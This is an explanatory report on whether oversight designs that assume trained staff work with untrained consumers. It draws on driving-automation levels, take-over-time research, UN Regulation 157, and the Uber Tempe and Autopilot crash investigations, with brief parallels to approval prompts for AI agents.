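# Human oversight designed for trained staff and used by untrained consumers: evidence from driving and AI agents

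## What does an oversight design assume about the person in charge?

In human oversight, a machine does a task while a person, the overseer, is expected to notice its errors and correct it or take over. Employees have overseen chemical plants, power networks and airliners this way for decades. Products that anyone can buy now need an overseer too, including cars that drive themselves in traffic jams and AI programs that carry out errands on a user's computer.

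Trained evaluators and end users can oversee much the same driving technology. A trained evaluator is someone instructed, selected or paid to watch or test a system. One example is a safety driver, whom a developer pays to sit in a prototype on public roads, watch what it does and take the wheel if it errs. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that industry guidelines make the safety driver solely responsible for the car's safe operation. An end user uses the product for their own purposes and needs no training in overseeing it. Someone who has bought the finished car may switch on its traffic-jam feature and read a phone. Some designs allow for this, though national traffic law may not.

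### Levels, requests and time

Whether the buyer may look away from the road depends on the level of automation. The standard scale comes from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineers' association. It runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and divides the driving between person and machine. Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed but recognises only some of the events that call for a response, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as dense traffic on a motorway, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, offers the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. SAE International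 describes the Level 2 driver's task as monitoring and the Level 3 driver's as being receptive, and it explains the difference with a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it.

A Level 3 car uses a take-over request to hand the driving back to the driver. Take-over time is the time from that request, or from the critical event, to the driver's first intervention. The time budget is the time the driver has before the system reaches its limit or the car hits something. If nobody takes over, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping by itself. SAE's definition does not guarantee this at Level 3, but the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules, requires it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, requires the car to escalate an unanswered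 request within 4 seconds. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request began before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites. Its nearest equivalent to the take-over request is the approval prompt, a request for the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Unlike a car, which keeps moving while its driver hesitates, the agent waits for an answer. Neither signal helps with a silent failure, an error that the overseer must notice without any warning.

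All these definitions describe what the person is supposed to do, as SAE International acknowledges. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify the level. A driver who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as its "fallback-ready user". A feature intended as Level 4, which needs no human fallback within its set conditions, remains Level 4 during road tests in which a safety driver supervises it. The same level can therefore apply to a prototype and to a car sold to the public, even though different kinds of people are behind the wheel.

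### From watching to acting

Any overseer has to complete five steps, and each involves assumptions about that person. The driving example in the table builds on a case in the SAE standard, in which a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. The agent example is made up.

| Step | Driver whose car meets a crash scene | User whose AI agent proposes to delete a folder | What the design assumes |
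|---|---|---|---|
| Attend, or respond to an alert | Looks up from the phone at the signal | Reads the approval prompt before clicking | Attention, and a motive to give it |
| Notice | Sees the blocked lane | Sees that the folder holds family photographs | Knowledge of what correct behaviour looks like |
| Understand | Realises the car will not find a way round | Realises there is no other copy | Knowledge of the system's limits |
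| Choose | Decides whether to stop or drive past | Decides to refuse, or to make a backup first | Authority to overrule, and willingness to bear the delay |
| Act in time | Brakes and steers without hitting anyone | Refuses before the files are gone | Skill and available time |

Failure at any one step is enough to lose the whole intervention. The catch rate, the share of errors or dangerous actions that the overseer detects and stops, is therefore a product:

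catch rate = P(attend) × P(notice, having attended) × P(understand, having noticed) × P(choose well, having understood) × P(act in time, having chosen well)

An overseer who manages each of the five steps 90% of the time catches only 59% of errors. If they pay attention only half the time but do the other four steps as well as before, they catch 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how an overseer who is good at nearly every step can still miss most errors.

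Designers try to use automatic monitoring to keep the driver attentive. UNECE requires a Level 3 car to look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If the car cannot confirm at least two such signs within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a take-over request. The car must also stop any film or game on its own screens as soon as a request begins, but this rule does not cover the driver's phone. For Level 2 cars, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires monitoring of the driver's hands, eyes or both, but acknowledges that such systems cannot currently directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

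It is harder to ensure that the driver knows when to step in. Level 3 designs leave most of the noticing to the car, since the UN rule requires it to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over control. If the car misses one, it fails without warning a driver who was allowed to look elsewhere. SAE does expect a Level 3 driver to respond to an evident fault even without a request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left. The driver can feel a burst tyre through the seat, but may get no such cue when the car misreads a lane marking.

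Makers typically explain the system's limits in the owner's manual. UNECE specifies what educational material manufacturers of Level 2 systems must provide, but admits that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand it. The same concern arose in June 2026, when the UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but cautioned that showing a car can drive is different from ensuring that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely.

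An oversight design assumes that the person in charge has the authority to intervene, and this is the one assumption that consumers may meet better than trained staff. A junior plant operator may have to call a supervisor before touching anything, while the owner of a car or a laptop can overrule the machine at any time. Under SAE International's scheme, the Level 3 driver decides whether and how to bring the car to a stop. However, the owner may lack any sound basis for the decision.

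### What "trained" contains

The training that distinguishes the safety driver from the buyer covers at least five things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

Domain skill is competence at the task itself, here driving. Instruction in the system is knowledge of how this automation behaves and where it fails. Selection means that an organisation has turned unsuitable people away. Being paid to watch gives the overseer a reason to keep looking when nothing happens, and usually frees them from other work. Finally, the overseer knows that somebody is observing them and will ask questions if their attention lapses.

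Safety drivers, at least on paper, get all five. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium is an industry group whose members have included Toyota, GM and Ford. For people testing Level 4 and Level 5 research cars, AVSC (2019) recommended a sequence of driver selection, basic driver training, training in the automated system, initial driving on public roads, and periodic re-evaluation. The suggested baseline for selection was three years of driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019). SAE International (2020) incorporated the consortium's material into its own guidance on road-testing prototypes, which also covers monitoring the test driver and debriefing after the drive. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) describes a skill endorsement for the job. All of this guidance is voluntary,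 so it shows what the industry thinks the job demands but not what any given safety driver received.

A buyer has a driving licence but may lack the other four components: instruction, selection, pay for watching and an observer. A test engineer who takes the car home for the weekend keeps the skill, instruction and selection but loses the pay and the observer. A professional programmer who uses an AI agent at work may have more domain skill than the people who tested it, but the employer pays for finished software and makes no separate allowance for watching the agent. Someone with no programming experience who has an agent build a website has none of the five components. The remedy depends on which components are missing. A manufacturer can offer a buyer instruction, but it can't realistically pay the buyer to watch the road, and a driver-facing camera only partly replaces a colleague who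 will ask questions afterwards.

In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in the Netherlands with eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners. The assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself but was driven by a hidden human. They mostly stayed attentive, even though the researchers had told them that they need not keep their eyes on the road while the system was active. Their expertise might explain this, but so might the experimenter beside them, the cameras recording them, the instruction to think aloud, or the short duration of the drive. Because these explanations are hard to separate, the result provides little evidence of how an owner would behave alone in the car in the third month of commuting. Bazilinskyy and colleagues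 also note that Level 3 may require competences, such as managing the change of control, that ordinary driver training and examination leave out.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Long before these products existed, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the job of supervising automation is badly designed even for professionals. The paper deals mainly with operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they know how to automate, which tends to be the routine work. Operators must do whatever the designers could not automate and step in when the automation fails. They are therefore left with the hardest interventions, without the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

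Bainbridge described several kinds of competence that operators lose when they monitor a process instead of running it. Physical skills, particularly their fine timing, deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring for a long time may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people best retrieve what they use often, and it develops only through practice with feedback. Operators also lose their sense of the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system acts on minimal information, and needs more skill than average because something is probably wrong. The UN's 10 seconds is short compared with that half hour, although a motorway lane is simpler to grasp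 than a chemical plant.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge, citing earlier vigilance research, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. This is awkward for consumer products, whose selling point is that they rarely need a person.

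The argument applies only partly to owners of today's Level 3 cars, who still drive by hand for part of every trip, so their basic skill should decay more slowly than a plant operator's. Bainbridge's concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators applies more strongly to people who will learn to drive, or to program, with the automation already there. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay, applies the analysis to office work in which AI agents act and a human operator monitors them.

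A related problem is automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has usually worked. Bainbridge observed that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has run acceptably for a long period. UNECE similarly says that drivers of Level 2 cars are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less. The word "complacency" suggests a moral failing, which is not always fair, because checking can take more time than it saves. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one action out of 1,000, each mistake takes up two hours of the user's time, and a check catches half of them. Checking an action then saves 3.6 seconds on average, so a longer check wastes the user's time. If the agent becomes ten times more reliable, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a third of a second. Users may leave out losses to other people, such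 as those in the next lane, which makes this calculation badly wrong. The calculation is different for safety drivers because they are paid to check whether or not they find a problem.

The evidence has to show how much less often end users catch errors than trained evaluators do when the same system makes the same errors, and at which step the difference arises. A low catch rate among consumers would not be enough on its own, because trained staff may also do badly. Bainbridge's half-hour limit was about highly motivated people. Instruction might help end users if they fail because they lack it, but if both groups fail at the same step, more training is unlikely to be enough and the machine has to change. Bainbridge took that view of failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. They need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure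 are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

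## How long do drivers need to take back control?

In experiments, drivers typically start to steer or brake about three seconds after the car signals them to take over. Understanding the surrounding traffic takes several times as long, and when nothing is urgent, some drivers wait far longer before doing anything. The time a Level 3 car should allow therefore depends on what counts as taking over and how slow a driver the designer plans for.

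### From the signal to the mirrors

When a take-over request sounds, a driver who is reading a phone at 120 km/h has to hear it, understand it, decide on a response, put the phone down, get their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, and then steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes this sequence and lists the points at which researchers usually stop timing: when the eyes leave the phone, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first intervenes. The steps can overlap, since people may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

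For *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, UDV, the accident research arm of the German insurance industry, gave 60 people aged 20 to 76 distracting tasks in a static driving simulator while the car drove. After a highly distracting drive, it took 3 to 4 seconds for 90% of them to look at the road, 6 to 7 seconds to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds to have switched the automation off. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have glanced at a mirror and at the speedometer, up to 5 seconds longer than for people who had been driving by hand.

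A driver who switches the automation off after 8 seconds and first checks a mirror after 13 travels about 170 metres in between at 120 km/h without looking behind. UDV's figures are the times by which 90% of the group had reached each stage, so they do not show that any particular driver had a gap of that length. The time of the first glance also does not show how aware a driver was of the traffic, since the driver may have taken in very little from it or may already have seen enough through the windscreen.

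Stable control is a further stage, which researchers judge by how much the steering wheel moves and how well the car holds its lane. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied it in a simulator whose automation switched off either at fixed intervals or when an eye tracker triggered it. Vehicle and eye-tracking measures suggested that drivers took about 15 seconds to resume control. This is close to UDV's figure for the mirrors, although the two experiments measured different things.

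Most studies of take-overs stop timing much earlier. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) define take-over time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters generally identify as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. They prefer this to the moment when the hands return to the wheel, because that moment hardly varies between traffic situations and may be mostly reflex. Their definition is the better of the two, but the 2-degree threshold is still very low, and a driver could meet it by swerving towards a car they have not seen.

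Take-over time measures when the driver acted, which is only one of the five steps any overseer has to complete. It doesn't show whether the driver noticed the right thing, understood it or chose well. Zhang and colleagues point to several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or mental strain responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering harshly. They add that a short take-over time can be a sign of danger, since people respond fastest when a crash is near. An alarm that startled drivers into braking hard would shorten the average take-over time but might cause a rear-end collision.

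### An average of averages

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in which 4,556 participants took over from Level 2 or higher automation after a request or a critical event. Experiments often test participants under several conditions, such as reading or not reading, in light or heavy traffic, so the studies yielded 520 mean take-over times, one for each condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

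The standard deviation of those 520 means was 1.45 seconds. This measures the variation between the averages of experimental conditions, not between individual drivers. Averaging hides the slow individuals. If 19 drivers respond in 2.5 seconds and the twentieth takes 12, the condition enters the pool as a mean of about 3 seconds. We therefore cannot conclude that a car allowing 6 seconds would suit almost everybody, even though the mean plus two standard deviations is only 5.6 seconds.

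Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may take their time in a simulator because they feel little risk, and that simulators may correctly show whether something makes take-overs faster or slower without giving accurate times. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which they calculate took only 1.14 seconds on average. The manufacturers were probably reporting on their own test drivers, who would have been watching the road with their hands near the wheel. If so, the difference reflects the drivers as well as the setting, and the 1.14-second average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner using a phone would take over.

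Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 mean take-over times to separate the factors that influence them. The baseline is a Level 3 car that sounds an alert in an urgent situation, with 8 seconds or less before a collision. The driver is looking at something other than the road but has nothing in their hands, and no other road users affect the decision. The table shows what the model predicts when one of these conditions changes.

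| Change from the baseline | Predicted mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| The alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The alert vibrates as well as sounding | 1.80 s |
| The driver must take other road users into account | 2.58 s |
| Medium urgency (for example, 8 to 15 seconds before a collision) | 2.75 s |
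| Low urgency (more time still, or no foreseeable collision) | 3.43 s |
| Level 2 car | 1.62 s |

The model is logarithmic, so its effects multiply. A Level 3 driver with a phone in hand, other traffic to consider and no urgent danger would take about 5.2 seconds on average, nearly twice the headline figure. Many drivers in the same position would take longer.

Handheld devices slowed take-overs in the model, in the comparison across studies, and in experiments that tested the same situation with and without one, so the effect is well supported. In those experiments a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than perceiving and processing the signal, and they recommend forbidding handheld activities when a take-over could be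 urgent. A mounted or head-up display might be safer. The UN rule covers the car's own screens, which leave the hands free and therefore delay drivers less.

The type of alert matters mostly when it is purely visual. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster with sound or vibration, although each comparison drew on five or fewer studies. A driver absorbed in a film can easily miss a light on the dashboard. Refinements to an alert that already makes a noise seem to add little. Alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not make people respond faster, though they may have helped people respond better, which take-over time does not measure.

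Urgency makes take-over times harder to interpret, because drivers take longer when they have more time. Across the pooled studies, mean take-over time was 2.25 seconds at high urgency, 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors, adjust their seat or finish the sentence they are reading. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do so, and take-over time reflects both. This could also explain why they found no consistent effect of age, even though several experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers may have slower reactions but take over sooner because they are more cautious.

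This makes it hard to compare trained evaluators with end users. A safety driver might respond in 2 seconds and an owner in 5, either because the owner is less able or because the owner saw no reason to rush. Instruction could help with a lack of ability, but an owner who sees no reason to rush needs a signal that makes clear how little time is left. Prior exposure also complicates the comparison, because drivers respond faster to a second take-over than to the first.

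Take-over times varied more in conditions where drivers were slower on average. Across 397 conditions, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation of take-over times within each condition was 0.82. Whatever slows the average driver, such as a phone or a lack of urgency, tends to slow the slowest drivers by even more seconds. Zhang and colleagues infer that average times provide some information about the slowest responses. They also stress that collisions depend on outliers, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe.

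### When nothing is urgent

Most take-overs should be routine, because the most common reason for one is an approaching motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that researchers had paid little attention to such cases and concentrated on emergencies. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over and hand back control on a motorway, both while monitoring the car and while reading a newspaper. The drivers were aged 20 to 52, the simulated car travelled at 70 mph, and a request came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*.

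The volunteers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, and reading the newspaper made their response times longer and more variable. The slowest response took more than 13 times as long as the fastest, even though the group was small, nobody was over 52, and everyone knew that another request would arrive within a minute. An owner might go half an hour without one. There is little reason to expect owners' response times to vary less, though part of the range surely reflects volunteers who could have responded faster but had no need to.

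Most experiments had given drivers much less time than that. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 25 studies by the same two researchers, in which the most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Mean take-over times for those budgets were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were given more time, so an experiment with a 7-second budget could not have shown that a driver with no time limit would take 20 seconds.

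Designers who treat those results as the time drivers need will allow too little time for ordinary use. Eriksson warned that giving drivers 7 seconds could produce a stressed transition in which they swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake hard. Such reactions are acceptable for avoiding a crash, but they create a new danger when the car is only approaching a motorway exit. Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of working from the mean or median. Eriksson and Stanton saw a wider shift in the field from designing for everybody to designing for an average driver.

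### How much time is enough?

Researchers' recommendations for how long drivers should have to take back control range from 5 to 15 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues, who give three reasons for the differences. The experiments used different drivers and situations. They also judged success differently, some by safety and others by comfort or smooth traffic flow. Finally, the suitable time depends on speed. One study found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

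Liang and colleagues propose that a car should set the budget afresh for each take-over:

time budget = predicted take-over time + take-over buffer

The car would predict how long this driver will take in this situation from information such as the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. The buffer gives the driver extra time to assess the traffic and carry out the manoeuvre, and it also allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues subtracted take-over times from the recommended budgets in ten studies and found a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of a mean take-over time of 2.65 seconds. More than two thirds of the recommended time therefore comes after the driver first touches the controls.

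Even this may be too little. Of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, eight recommended the longest time budget they had tested or a longer one. Several had compared only two budgets, such as 4 and 7 seconds, which can show that 4 seconds is too short but not that 7 is enough. Wu and colleagues, who tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds in 2024, recommended 15. Wan and Wu, by contrast, tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and recommended 10, because they wanted take-overs to be efficient as well as safe.

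Too much time can also cause trouble. If the car issues a take-over request long before anything is visibly wrong, the driver may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues hypothesise that the relationship is an upside-down U, in which results improve as the time budget grows past the predicted take-over time and then slowly worsen. They want others to test this curve, as its shape isn't based on measured values. They say that safety stays high beyond the peak, and that mainly efficiency and the driver's experience decline. A longer budget is therefore the safer choice when the designer is unsure, because a few extra seconds usually just annoy the driver, while too little time can lead to an injury. Older drivers may not even be annoyed, since those in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

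An adaptive time budget makes sense for planned take-overs, where the exit is known several kilometres ahead and the car can alert a driver using a laptop earlier than one watching the road. It helps much less with unexpected obstacles. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, so if its sensors detect an obstacle 200 metres ahead, it can't give the driver 10 seconds, however accurately it predicts the time they need. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019, recommending longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. The prediction is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues class camera-based measures of attention as still emerging and sensitive to poor lighting, and regard physiological sensors as prone to noise.

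### What the ten-second rule gives the driver

UN Regulation No. 157 requires at least 10 seconds between a takeover request and the minimal risk manoeuvre, regardless of speed. This is slightly more than the 8.65-second average of the recommended budgets in Liang and colleagues' calculation, but less than UDV's 12 to 15 seconds for the mirrors. The hazard may still be less than 10 seconds away, however, and UNECE treats foreseeable and unforeseeable events differently.

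For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue a takeover request early enough to stop completely before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. In either case, the car must keep driving while it waits for a response. If a collision becomes imminent, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as it can if necessary. If the car works as the regulation intends, a driver who responds late should therefore find it slowing down or stopped.

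The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Purely visual alerts did very badly in the experiments. When a moving car escalates an unanswered request, it must add a physical cue, such as vibration or a brief jolt of the brakes. The driver can end the request by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Holding the wheel alone is not enough unless the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, which it can do by detecting a gaze towards the road or mirrors, or a head movement directed at the driving task. The regulation is stricter here than most experiments, which would have stopped timing at the first turn of the wheel, but its checks can't establish that the driver has understood what they are looking at.

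If the driver does nothing, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, a car that kept its speed for 10 seconds and then braked at that rate would stop after about 14 seconds and 200 metres. At 130 km/h, it would need about 19 seconds and 520 metres. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops, so a slow driver has another 4 to 9 seconds after the first 10. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds, by which time either car would have stopped.

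The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, but one that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in its own lane. That is a nuisance in a traffic jam but could be deadly on a fast motorway, and UNECE allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes while stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a list of the regulation's amendments, the original version applied only up to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. After stopping, the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the automated system again until they restart the engine.

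### The same median with different drivers

Averages are a poor basis for a fixed limit like this one, as a small calculation shows. It is illustrative and does not describe any real car. Take-over times are skewed, with most responses bunched together and a long tail of slow ones, and a lognormal distribution has roughly that shape. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. If T is the take-over time, B the time budget, m the median take-over time and s the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm of T), the share of drivers who respond too late is:

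P(T > B) = 1 − Φ((ln B − ln m)/s)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. If the median is 6 seconds and the budget is 10 seconds, ln 10 − ln 6 is about 0.51, and the result depends only on s.

| Spread (s) | Mean take-over time | Share who miss the 10 seconds | Budget that only 1% would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 s | 4% | 12 s |
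| 0.45 | 6.6 s | 13% | 17 s |
| 0.6 | 7.2 s | 20% | 24 s |

In every row, half the drivers respond within 6 seconds, and the means differ by less than a second. Yet in 1,000 take-overs, drivers in the first row would miss the limit 44 times and those in the last row 197 times. A manufacturer that tests its own staff, who have similar training and habits, might find a spread of 0.3. If its customers have the same median but a spread of 0.6, the test will correctly predict their typical response time but fewer than a quarter of their late responses.

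Both values are realistic. For a lognormal distribution, s can be calculated from the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Liang and colleagues list both figures for 28 experimental conditions, and these imply values of s between about 0.26 and 0.56. The narrowest spread was among young drivers having a phone conversation in moderate traffic, who averaged 3.70 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.97. The widest was among people alerted by vibration alone while watching a video, who averaged 2.18 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.33. The second group was much faster on average, so a designer who compared only the means would have judged it safer.

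A small test can miss slow drivers even if the right kind of people take part. Many of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled had about 20 participants. If 1% of drivers would take back control too late, a test with 20 randomly chosen drivers has an 82% chance of including none of that 1%.

The lognormal curve also assumes that everybody responds eventually. Zhang and colleagues note that in some experiments a few participants never reacted at all, and that the reported means left them out. Suppose that 2% of drivers are asleep or otherwise unable to respond, and that the rest have a median of 6 seconds and a spread of 0.3. About 6% of all drivers would then miss a 10-second limit. Doubling the limit to 20 seconds would give nearly all the slow drivers enough time, but it would not help the 2% who cannot respond, whose safety depends entirely on what the car does by itself.

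## What went wrong when handovers failed on real roads?

Drivers in take-over experiments usually know that a request will come. But in the best-documented crashes, the car gave its first clear warning only seconds before impact, sometimes less than a second. Until then, safety depended on a person watching the road without being prompted.

| | Uber test car, 2018 | Tesla Autopilot, 2018 to 2023 | Xiaomi SU7, 2025 |
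|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Prototype meant to drive itself on mapped routes | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Overseer | Trained, paid operator | Consumers | Consumer |
| Warning | A sound 0.2 s before impact | In crashes at emergency scenes, mostly a collision warning just before impact | An obstacle alert 2 to 4 s before impact |
| Time available | 2 to 4 s for an attentive operator | 5 s or more in 59 of 109 crashes | 2 to 4 s after the alert; unknown before it |
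| Assumption that failed | Attention | Mostly attention, sometimes knowledge of what was switched on | Enough time after the alert, and perhaps attention before it |

### A trained operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had built the system to do all the driving on mapped routes, which corresponds to Level 4, and put an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it.

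The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never determined that she was walking into the car's path. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second at that point to guard against false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in, but the car gave the operator no alert during that second. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the brakes went on 0.7 seconds after it.

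This was a silent failure for the operator. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when the woman was already in the next lane, and hard braking would have stopped it in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had just under 2 seconds to see her and react, or about 3.5 seconds if they had spotted her as early as the sensors did.

Two seconds is tight, given that distracted drivers in experiments typically needed two or three. But Uber told its operators to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and the car may not have needed to stop completely. Volvo, which made the car, simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber had not disabled it during automated driving. In 17 of 20 variations, braking from 1.4 seconds before impact slowed the car enough for the woman to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her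 at less than 10 mph.

The operator looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. Her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look away, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds.

This case is the strongest objection to the simple view that training solves the problem. Uber screened candidates' driving records and gave them at least three weeks of instruction. On a closed course, trainees faced motorised dummies to learn to scan for jaywalking pedestrians, the kind of hazard this operator later missed. They had to pass a written test and a driving test before going out with a mentor. After her training, the operator completed the Tempe route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her overall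 performance. The NTSB ruled out driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

She had the skill, instruction, selection and pay that distinguish a safety driver from a car buyer, but she mostly lacked an observer. A camera faced her, but Uber's managers rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Over about ten months, the checks they did make caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, of whom Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The rate of violations is unknown because Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing. Until autumn 2017, a second employee also sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then removed that employee and gave the logging to the driver, on a simpler tablet, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB considered the second employee both a backup pair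 of eyes and a reminder to the driver of what the job was.

Even good training doesn't help an overseer who isn't looking, but the Tempe crash does not show that training is useless. Although the NTSB called the operator's streaming of a show at work deliberate, it also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for having no effective countermeasure. Those findings and the 18 phone violations make it hard to dismiss the crash as one operator's misconduct that reveals little about oversight in general.

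When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it added training, including at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation. It also brought back the second employee, limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, and cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. It installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. A carmaker could sell the chime to the public, but it could hardly supply a second employee or a supervisor for each driver.

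### Google's commuters

Google had run into the same problem with its own employees years earlier, and described it in the October 2015 monthly report of its self-driving car project. In autumn 2012, it lent automated Lexus cars to volunteers from outside the project team for the motorway part of their commutes. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they must pay attention all the time. The volunteers signed forms promising to do so and knew they would be on camera. Over the following weeks, Google saw some of them stop paying attention, including one who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

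Google concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it difficult to switch between driving and letting the car drive. It considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided to develop cars that need no human intervention.

These volunteers were between safety drivers and customers. They had instructions and a camera, but they were on their way to work and nobody was paying them to watch the road. Their behaviour suggests that a camera is not enough if nobody reacts to what it records until later. The evidence is thin, though, because Google published an anecdote without saying how many volunteers lapsed or how often, and the anecdote supported the product strategy Google was explaining.

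### Consumers with Autopilot

The largest body of evidence about consumers comes from an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or the evidence was inconclusive.

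In 211 crashes, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the 211 crashes, NHTSA had enough data to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

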